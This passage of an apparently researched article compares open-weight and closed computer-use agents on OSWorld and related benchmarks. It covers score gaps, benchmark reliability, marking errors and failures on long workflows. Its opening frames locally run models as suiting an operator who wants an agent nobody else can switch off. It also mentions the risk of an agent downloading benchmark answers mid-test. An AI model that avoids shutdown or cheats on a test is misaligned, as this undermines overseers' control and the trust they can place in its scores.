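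These models are much larger than the retrofits that match them. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro have about a trillion parameters each, and MiniMax M3 has 428 billion. Yu and colleagues ran every model below 100 billion parameters on one server with eight H200 processors, while Kimi K3 took six. Most people who download Kimi K3 will therefore have to rent the machines or pay a hosting company, which could refuse to serve them. A model like Holo3 is far easier to use for an operator who wants an agent that nobody else can switch off.

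H Company's Holo3.1 comes in versions as small as 0.8 billion parameters, and the 35-billion-parameter version is also available in compressed form for local machines. Its successor, Holo4, comes in 27-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions, both with open weights.

### How far behind the closed models

The next table compares open-weight models with the highest-scoring OpenAI or Anthropic model generally available at about the same time, as listed by XLANG Lab, Steel.dev or Yu and colleagues. It excludes composite agents and harnesses that add code, some of which scored higher.

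| Month | Open-weight model | Score | Closed model | Score | Closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% (official) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% (official, 50 steps) | 9.1 points |
| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% (official) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% (official) | 17.9 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% (official) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% (Anthropic) | 3.0 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% (official) | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% (OpenAI) | 1.9 |
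| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% (official) | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% (OpenAI) | −5.4 |
| June 2026 | MiniMax M3 | 75.2% (official) | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% (Anthropic) | 9.8 |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% (Xiaomi) | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% (official, August) | 4.0 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 84.2% (Yu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 86.3% (Yu and colleagues) | 2.1 |

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, a downloadable agent outscored every generally available OpenAI and Anthropic model in these lists. Two closed models outside the table, the larger Holo3 (78.85%) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (initially 79.6%), came closer to it than GPT-5.4 did. Only selected customers could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later raised its figure to 85.4% on the revised harness.

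Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The scores from Holo3's two official runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as large as the November gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to interpret in months than in points. One way to calculate it is to find, for each closed model, the first open-weight model in these lists that equalled its score, and count the months between the two.

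| Closed score to match | Date | Open-weight model that matched it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | May 2025 | OpenCUA-72B, 45.0% | 1 October 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.4% | 29 September 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 63.3% | 27 January 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 66.3% | 24 November 2025 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 77.8% | 31 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.4, 75.0% | 5 March 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 77.8% | 31 March 2026 | 26 days |
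| Claude Opus 4.8, 83.4% | 28 May 2026 | Kimi K3, 84.2% | By November 2026 | 6 months at most |

The typical lag is four months, and it hasn't clearly grown or shrunk. The fourth row would change if it included the self-reported score of 76.26% that The AGI Company, a start-up, published for its OSAgent in October 2025. Measured against that score, Holo3 was five months behind. OSAgent's weights don't appear to be public.

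The last row is only an upper limit, because its November date is when Yu and colleagues ran their tests, and Kimi K3 is older. In the same tests, Qwen-CUA, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter agent, scored 84.0%. Yu and colleagues class both Qwen-CUA and Qwen3.8-Max as open, but according to Steel.dev, the weights Alibaba has published for Qwen3.8-Max can't process images, so they can't be used for an agent that works from screenshots. For the hosted version, Alibaba reports 86.1%, and Yu and colleagues measured 82.8%.

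OSWorld-Verified probably understates how far open agents lag behind proprietary ones. Scores in the eighties leave little room for a better model to pull ahead, and Epoch AI describes the tasks as simple ones in Linux applications. CUA-Master trails Claude Opus 5 by six points on OSWorld-Verified and by 27 on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0.

### Windows, macOS and Android

OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, which few office workers use. The benchmarks WindowsAgentArena, macOSWorld and AndroidWorld test agents on more common live systems. Developers reported all the scores below, either for their own models or for others they compared, and none of the scores went through an official process like XLANG Lab's.

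| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | macOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 33.9 | 24.1 | – | 50.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B thinking | 52.9 | 35.1 | – | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0 | 42.9 | – | 63.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B thinking | 56.0 | 44.1 | – | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.6 | 40.7 | 30.4 | – |
| CUA-Master-27B | 80.2 | 56.2 | 43.0 | – |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a lower score on Windows doesn't prove that an agent is worse at using Windows. An agent's gain over its backbone is more informative. CUA-Master removed 56% of its backbone's failures on OSWorld-Verified, but only 26% on WindowsAgentArena and 18% on macOSWorld. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 15 points higher than the thinking version of its backbone on OSWorld-Verified, but only about one point higher on WindowsAgentArena. The instruct version gained more on Windows, rising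 from 30.9% to 44.8%.

Too little practice on Windows and Mac might explain this for some agents. This explanation is less convincing for CUA-Master, because Yu and colleagues built practice machines for all three desktop systems.

Alibaba's own models also improved much more on Linux than on Windows, and did not improve on macOS. Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the score on OSWorld-Verified, the Linux benchmark, rose from 61.4% to 81.2%. The WindowsAgentArena score rose from 47.4% to 54.4%, while the macOSWorld score fell from 40.7% to 39.2%.

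Of the desktop systems, macOS has the lowest scores. CUA-Master scored 43.0% on macOSWorld, the best of the seven open models that Yu and colleagues ran. Shell commands help on a Mac as they do elsewhere. On MacAgentBench, which allows both clicks and shell commands, Qwen-CUA led with 65.3%, while CUA-Master scored 59.9% and its backbone 44.3%. On Windows, UI-Mate-27B, which the team also classes as open, led with 63.2%, although CUA-Master beat it on OSWorld-Verified. Yu and colleagues ran no closed models on these three benchmarks, so their results can't show whether open models lag behind closed ones on Windows or macOS.

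In an older comparison on WindowsAgentArena, ByteDance's downloadable model scored far below its unreleased ones. Xu and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 at 42.1% and its downloadable 7-billion-parameter version at 15.9%. UI-TARS-2, whose weights ByteDance has kept private, scored 50.6%.

Open agents do best on phones. In a table from early 2026, GUI-Owl-1.5's 8-billion-parameter thinking model completed 71.6% of AndroidWorld tasks and UI-TARS-2 completed 73.3%. The closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.7% and 56.0%. Developers have long had far more recordings of phone use than of desktop use, which probably helped. Phone screens also show fewer controls at a time.

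The gain was even larger on MobileWorld, where the agent has to both operate a phone's screen and call outside tools. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 9.0%, and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B instruct, which is built on it, scored 46.8%. Alibaba had trained GUI-Owl to call tools, so Qwen3-VL's 9.0% is a poor measure of how well it could use a phone by touch alone.

A better harness can raise a model's phone and desktop scores without additional training. Yang and colleagues report that the StateAct harness raised the score of Salesforce's in-house model SFR-CUA, whose weights are not public, from 68.1% to 84.1% on AndroidWorld and from 40.9% to 51.2% on WindowsAgentArena.

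## Checking whether a benchmark score can be trusted

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 officially scores 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 50.8% for the same model over three runs on OSWorld. Both numbers can be correct, because a score also depends on the test conditions. Picking the best of several attempts, lenient grading and training on similar tasks raise it. Tight step limits, vague instructions, broken tasks and overly strict grading lower it. Readers can check for most of these before relying on a score.

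### The version of the tasks

The name "OSWorld" doesn't identify an exact set of tasks. Authors often use it for the set revised in July 2025, which has kept changing. Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks in regular use and found that XLANG Lab had altered about 10% of the instructions since the revision. Repairs tend to raise scores because they make some impossible tasks possible, so part of a newer model's apparent improvement can come from the repairs.

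About 10% of OSWorld's tasks use live websites, and changes to those sites usually lower scores. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor. The marking script looks for elements at exact places in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab found that another task relied on a CSV export that Speedtest.net had since removed. Some sites also blocked the test machines as bots.

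Evaluators may also leave out the eight Google Drive tasks. An agent that completes 80% of the other 361 would score 78.3% on the full set if it failed all eight.

### The step budget

Scores with different step limits aren't comparable, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20-point rise between 15 and 100 steps showed. According to a count cited by Epoch AI, the median task needs at least six actions, but about 12% of tasks need more than 20 and 5% need more than 50. An agent that performs one mouse or keyboard action per step therefore can't score much above 95% with a 50-step limit.

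How much an agent can do in one step also varies. Under the same step limit, agents can do more if they can run scripts or, like Qwen-UI-Agent, output several actions at once.

### The allowed actions

Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. One example is closing a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer from the command line. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended GUI work, such as filling every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A rise in the score could therefore come largely from better coding.

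An agent labeled "GUI-only" may still use code to complete tasks. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no tool for running code.

In OS-Helix, Yang and colleagues tested agents with and without access to code. Their trained 27-billion-parameter agent completed 62.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with it and 52.1% without it. For the untrained backbone, Qwen3.5-27B, access to code made no difference on OSWorld-Verified but raised the WindowsAgentArena score from 40.8% to 56.4%.

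Using code can also lower an agent's score. Some of OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks are impossible only through the GUI, and an agent that completes one with a script receives no credit. Because the correct answer to an impossible task is FAIL, an agent that gave that answer every time would score about 8%, more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's official 5.0%.

### The number of attempts

Agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs.

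Suppose that an agent completes a task in $c$ of $n$ runs. If someone picks $k$ of those runs at random, the chance that all of them succeeded (pass^k) and the chance that at least one did (pass@k) are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs on a task and $k = 3$, pass^k is 35/120, or 29%, while pass@k is 119/120, or 99%. The same agent can look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on which metric the report averages over the tasks.

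| Model | Average of single runs | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 (closed) | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in Agent S3 | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% |

Requiring all three runs to succeed lowers the open-weight models' scores by 30% to 45% and Claude's by 13%. The right-hand column is more useful for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

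Randomness in the model's output explains only part of this. Always taking the most likely output made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more consistent but Qwen3-VL less so. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's average from 70.2% to 67.5%. Vague instructions matter too. Rewriting them to spell out what the marking script required raised GPT-5's average from 57.6% to 68.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 55.5%. Allowing up to five retries, with feedback on what had gone wrong, raised Kimi's score to 72.7%, about 22 points above its original average.

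An agent's average score varies much less between runs than its results on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Most entries in the official OSWorld-Verified list, as Yutori reproduces it, come from a single run. For entries with several runs, the standard deviations range from 0.2 to 2.2 points.

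### Who ran the test

Before XLANG Lab began running agents itself, groups tested them on their own versions of the environment, and the lab says some modified tasks to get higher scores. Machine speed could also affect the result. On some newly started cloud machines, LibreOffice took a minute to open.

The lab publishes the trajectories of its official runs, so outsiders can inspect what the agent did. But an official score applies only to the harness used in that run, as the two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed.

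### Practice on similar tasks

Contamination means that benchmark material has reached the model before or during the test. OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, so they can end up in training data, and its machines are online, so an agent could download the answers during the test. Epoch AI rates the risk as medium and knows of no agent that has cheated in this way.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. According to Steel.dev, The AGI Company trained OSAgent by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines. That means OSAgent was trained in the benchmark's own environment, though not necessarily on its test tasks.

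Builders can check how much familiarity with a benchmark's applications raises an agent's score. Yang and colleagues removed every training sample from OSWorld's nine application areas, which cut their desktop data from about 31,000 samples to 17,000. The score fell only from 62.8% to 62.3%, so their agent evidently depended little on practice with those applications. The experiment can't rule out contamination in the backbone model, which Alibaba had trained earlier.

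### Errors in the marking

According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. Some checkers are too strict. In one task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script accepts only noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. Other checkers are too lax. When a user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, the script passes any lower value, including an unreadable 10%. The highest scores are now around 90%, so such errors could account for many of the best agents' remaining failures.

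Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They drew the runs at random from public collections, balancing them across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately examined the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. The human labels decided those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 kept the label that both models had chosen.

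| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10% to 22%. The samples from individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks against each other. Most of the wrong verdicts in OSWorld came from scripts that didn't recognise an alternative solution. One broken task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench's broken tasks, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

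The labels involved a lot of judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the estimated share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, each model found about 40% fewer cases where correct work had been rejected.

For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful:

| Stage | Share | Kinds of failure, with number of runs |
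|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), checking badly or not at all (4) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Going round in circles (20), departing from the instructions (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
| Execution and grounding | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong place or control (9), using a tool wrongly (6), losing earlier information (2) |
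| Outside these stages | 4.9% | – |
| Impossible to assign | 6.6% | – |

In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Poor grounding was the first decisive mistake in only nine runs. The two models agreed only moderately on these diagnoses, so the shares are approximate, but poor grounding accounted for far fewer runs than either of the two largest groups.

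The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often a benchmark accepts incorrect work. Other studies suggest that this is common too. *Veritas* (2026) reports 158 confirmed faults in official checkers outside OSWorld, of which 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 too strict. One checker for a gene-expression task took no points off for genes the agent had listed wrongly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web runs that annotators had marked as successful, and rejected eight of them.

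A reader therefore can't simply use the audit's findings to correct a score. Suppose an agent scores 45% on OSWorld-Verified. If 14% of its failures were really successes, as in the audit, the score would be almost eight points too low. But lenient checkers may also have given it some points it didn't earn, and nobody can tell from this audit how many.

### A test on other software

The most direct way to check a score is to give the agent new tasks. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. AI agents wrote the tasks, the files and the checkers, which read the application's state instead of screenshots. The checkers matched human judgments on 113 of 120 runs, while a language model acting as judge matched them on 95.

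| Model | Reported on OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, tasks fully completed | OpenComputer, average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |

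GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its OSWorld-Verified score on another benchmark, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B kept 11%. EvoCUA-8B's score also fell, and its original 46.1% is an official result, so an exaggerated original score can't explain the drop. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models don't generalise well from one benchmark to another.

Small model size seems to explain more of this drop than builders fitting their agents too closely to OSWorld. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model that nobody had retrofitted, fell about as far as the two retrofitted models. The three models with fewer than ten billion parameters all scored between 5% and 11% on OpenComputer, while Qwen3.5-27B did much better and the far larger Kimi K2.6 kept 80% of its OSWorld-Verified score. Overfitting may also have contributed, since GUI-Owl led EvoCUA, the other retrofitted model, by six points on OSWorld-Verified but trailed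 it by five on OpenComputer.

The tasks are also harder. Wei and colleagues rejected short and simple ones, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every check. Tasks have 6.9 checks on average. If the checks were independent, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each one would complete 48% of the tasks, and an agent with a 70% chance would complete under 9%. This scoring magnifies differences between agents. GPT-5.4 completed twelve times as many tasks as GUI-Owl but passed only about three times the share of checks.

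An unfamiliar harness may also have lowered the small agents' scores, since training can make an agent dependent on one format of prompts and actions. Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash had to use an action format modelled on Qwen's and completed just 16.4% of the tasks. GUI-Owl and EvoCUA averaged about 70 steps per task against GPT-5.4's 19, although GPT-5.4 often combined several operations in one step. Running each agent in its developer's own harness on the same tasks would show how much the harness matters. Whatever the causes, a score of around 50% on OSWorld-Verified is poor evidence that a small agent can handle unfamiliar software.

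### One backbone, several scores

Qwen3.5-27B is a good example for these checks because its reported scores on OSWorld-Verified differ. Yang and colleagues got 46.6% with GUI actions and a limit of 50 steps, while Alibaba reported 56.2% and Yu and colleagues reported 54.6%.

Adding access to code left the score at 46.5%, so that doesn't explain the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain eight to ten points. The step limit may have contributed, since the model averaged 32 steps per task in Yu and colleagues' tests and some runs must have been much longer. Yang and colleagues also showed the model at most eight earlier screenshots, each 1504 by 832 pixels, and other settings might suit it better. But their harness doesn't seem to be bad for this model in general, because they measured 40.8% on WindowsAgentArena, almost exactly the 40.7% that Yu and colleagues found. The cause is more likely something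 specific to the OSWorld runs, such as the task version or blocked websites.

How much the retrofit appears to help depends on the baseline. OS-Helix's best agent scored 66.4%, 20 points above the team's own baseline but only 10 above Alibaba's. In a separate comparison, the same paper lists the backbone at 42.6% without code, four points below the backbone's other GUI-only score. That difference is larger than the 3.7 points that reinforcement learning added to the agent.

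### What a sound report states

A sound report gives the date or version of the task files, the number of tasks, the step limit and whether one step can include several actions. It states what the agent was allowed to do, how many runs the score is based on and whether anyone selected among them. It includes the backbone's score in the same harness, so that readers can see what the retrofit added, and explains how the builders kept test tasks out of the training data. It also gives the uncertainty in its results. For example, OS-Helix's 3.7-point gain from reinforcement learning has a 95% interval of 0.9 to 8.3 points.

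Dong and colleagues also want evaluators to fix and publish the operating system image, application versions and harness software. They ask for full trajectories with screenshots, and they want benchmark makers to measure how often their checkers reject correct work. They propose reporting the cost per verified success, which includes the money spent on failures. If 100 attempts cost $50 and 40 succeed, the agent costs 50 cents per attempt but $1.25 per verified success.

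## Finding where the agents fail on real software

MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, has an official score of 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified's short desktop tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, it completes five of 108 tasks, or 4.6%. Recordings of its runs show that it sometimes misses the button it is trying to click. More often, it loses track of the user's request, a problem also found in much stronger closed models.

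### Scores on long workflows

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include filling in a visa application, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. They are long because later steps depend on earlier ones, not because the agent repeats one operation many times. Three-quarters involve at least two applications or services. XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites for the benchmark, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so the pages stay the same between tests. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask the user a question, and a language model plays the user.

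The average task has about 27 checkpoints, and binary completion requires the agent to meet all of them. These were the first results with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
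| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $3.80 |

XLANG Lab describes the last three as open-source models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could output several actions per step, but this explains little of Opus's lead, since it still completed 18.5% of the tasks when limited to one action per step. Extra steps did little to help the open models finish tasks. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, raising Kimi K2.6's limit from 300 steps to 500 increased its partial score from 14.4% to 22.1%, but it completed 4.6% of the tasks both times.

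Closed models have improved a lot since then. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score. A second entry with the same reasoning and batching settings has 31.4% and 68.3%, perhaps because the tasks or the harness had changed. XLANG Lab publishes the benchmark in dated releases and warns against comparing scores across them. The results in the table come from the June 2026 release, whereas *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) uses a later one. The simulated user can also differ: it is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in XLANG Lab's runs and Qwen3.7-Plus in those of *LongHorizon-Harness*.

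Among newer open models, Alibaba's Qwen-CUA comes close to the best closed results from June. *Qwen-CUA* reports 18.5% binary completion and a 48.4% partial score. A version with more than a trillion parameters reaches 21.2% and 53.3%. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives 13.9% and 40.0% for its agent. Alibaba has not announced a release of that agent's weights.

Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scores very differently depending on who ran the test. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 58.3%. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, measured 28.5% on 52 selected tasks, and Zhou and colleagues measured 40.7% on 82 tasks with clicks and keystrokes alone. The closed GPT-6 Astra varied much less across the same three sources, from 67.1% to 76.9%. Kimi K3 may need a harness that suits it, but a basic incompatibility can't explain the 28.5%.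 Aggarwal and colleagues found that both models scored 89.6% at comparable settings on 50 short tasks from the original OSWorld, and that the large gap between them appeared only on the long tasks.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One OSWorld 2.0 user has attended a conference, given a talk at Stanford and now wants the costs back. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the travel policy is open on the screen. In a run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes in detail, the agent worked across five applications:

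| Step | What the agent did | What it had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Read the travel policy | The account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare |
| 102 | Opened an Airbnb receipt | The total of $2,353.99, not the $1,846.00 for the nights alone |
| 139 | Opened an earlier expense report | An employee number and cost centre that appear nowhere else |
| 249 | Filtered the bank's list of transactions | Two flights and two stays that match the receipts |
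| 274 | Wrote a script to assemble three attachments | Every piece of evidence. **Some images were missing from the claim.** |
| 290 onwards | Filled in a form with five expense lines | The right location for the daily allowance. **This contained errors.** |
| 492 | Submitted the claim | A final check against the policy. **The errors were still there.** |

The agent earned a partial score of 0.76 and no credit towards binary completion. An accounts department would probably have returned the claim.

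The agent could do each individual operation. It found the hidden employee number and matched the receipts to the bank charges, which are the parts that look hardest. Its difficulty was applying rules from step 9 correctly hundreds of steps later. XLANG Lab's researchers think agents can lose such details before they need them because they keep them only in compressed reasoning.

### Information that is hidden, scattered or out of date

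The researchers conclude that current agents are weakest at working out unstated information, tracking many items, settling conflicts between sources, and adapting when the task changes.

In one task that combines several of these, an accountant asks the agent to fill in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it listed rejected purchases, altered a row it should have left alone and missed a late approval. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the approval too. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote the same row.

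In another task, MiniMax M3 had to collect applicants' CVs. It identified the applicants but delivered only one of the expected files. Weaker agents also tend to guess when they should ask. In a visa application task, the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

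The scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion. The table shows partial scores on tasks that contain each difficulty, but many tasks contain several.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated information | 43 | 50.4 | 47.3 | 24.4 |
| Many items to track | 43 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 23.2 |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 24.3 |
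| Changes during the task | 10 | 45.1 | 46.2 | 17.9 |
| Precise visual work | 45 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 19.8 |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 15.0 |
| Knowing when to ask the user | 6 | 52.0 | 43.1 | 16.8 |
| Screens that keep moving | 6 | 36.1 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 22.3 |

On the first three difficulties, every model scored close to its own average. MiniMax M3 scored below its average when the task changed, when it had to follow a tutorial or ask a question, and especially when the screen moved. The researchers' review of individual runs supports their view better than these scores do, since it recorded whether an agent had reached a difficulty and failed because of it. A low score alone can't show that, because the agent may have failed earlier for another reason.

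### Little effort spent on repair

XLANG Lab also classified what agents were doing in each stretch of five steps. The agents spent 15.5% of their effort locating things on the screen, 13.8% working out how the software behaves and 9.8% checking results. Every model spent less than 7% recovering from errors and repairing them.

The researchers expect large gains from more self-repair. That seems plausible, but an agent also has to notice its errors, and effort alone isn't enough. MiniMax M3 devoted the largest share of effort to self-repair and still did badly. Agents can also spend many steps without earning any credit. Qwen-CUA's runs that earned some credit averaged 186 steps, compared with 219 for all its runs, so the runs that earned nothing must have averaged more than 219.

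MiniMax M3 often wavered between writing code and using the GUI. XLANG Lab uses the word "churn" for runs dominated by searching, retrying and changing approach. *OSWorld 2.0* reports churn in 24% of MiniMax M3's runs in its main text but 43% in its appendix, so the exact share is uncertain. Both figures are the highest among the four models compared, and MiniMax M3 also had the largest share of runs scoring zero, at 45%. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code in more than 70% of its runs and rarely churned. Wavering may cause failure, as the researchers suggest, but agents may also change approach because they are already stuck.

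### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step,

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$$

Runs on the original OSWorld average about 30 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that finishes three out of four short tasks would, at the same reliability per step, finish one out of 25 long tasks. To finish half of the long tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

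Recovery changes this result dramatically. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do lasting harm, its chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and 318 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success from 4% to 20%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 73%. Here a repaired error counts as one that never happened. The true benefit is somewhat smaller, because repairs take extra steps in which the agent can make new mistakes.

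Real failures don't follow the simple formula. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 20% would fall to 4%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, 19% of those that take 45 to 90 minutes and 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. It then completed only 5% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. MiniMax M3 completed none of the 38 tasks longer than 137 minutes. Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, but the pattern in Opus's results suggests that particular obstacles matter as well as length.

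Repeated runs also suggest that some failures are not random. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 short OSWorld tasks. It completed 42 of them every time and six of them never. Its average success rate was 87%, so if failures were spread randomly across runs, it would almost never fail the same task all five times. Giving this agent more attempts would do little good, though the six tasks could themselves be faulty. Open models have been less consistent. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 often failed tasks that it had completed in another run, so random slips seem to account for more of its failures.

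### Missed clicks and wasted steps

A test that checks only the final state can't show which action went wrong, so *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines every step. The benchmark was developed at NVIDIA and has 305 tasks, each divided into an average of nine subgoals that the agent has to reach in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on 94% of subgoals, so the team used it as the judge when comparing models.

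| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Clicks that made progress | Average steps spent on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 77.7% | 92.5% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 75.7% | 89.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next (125 billion parameters) | 55.1% | 72.4% | 22.5 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 39.3% | 41.9% | 20.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 32.7 |
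| MiniMax M3 (428 billion) | 28.9% | 39.0% | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.7% | 29.6% | 24.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 65.9% | 12.5 |

A click may make no progress because the agent chose the wrong target or because it missed the right one. In MiniMax M3's runs, Wang and colleagues found frequent misses on simple controls, such as the button that closes a window. M3 could hardly have scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified if it regularly missed such buttons, so the harness may have caused some of the misses. M3 also kept trying subgoals that couldn't be done, spending an average of 81 steps on each.

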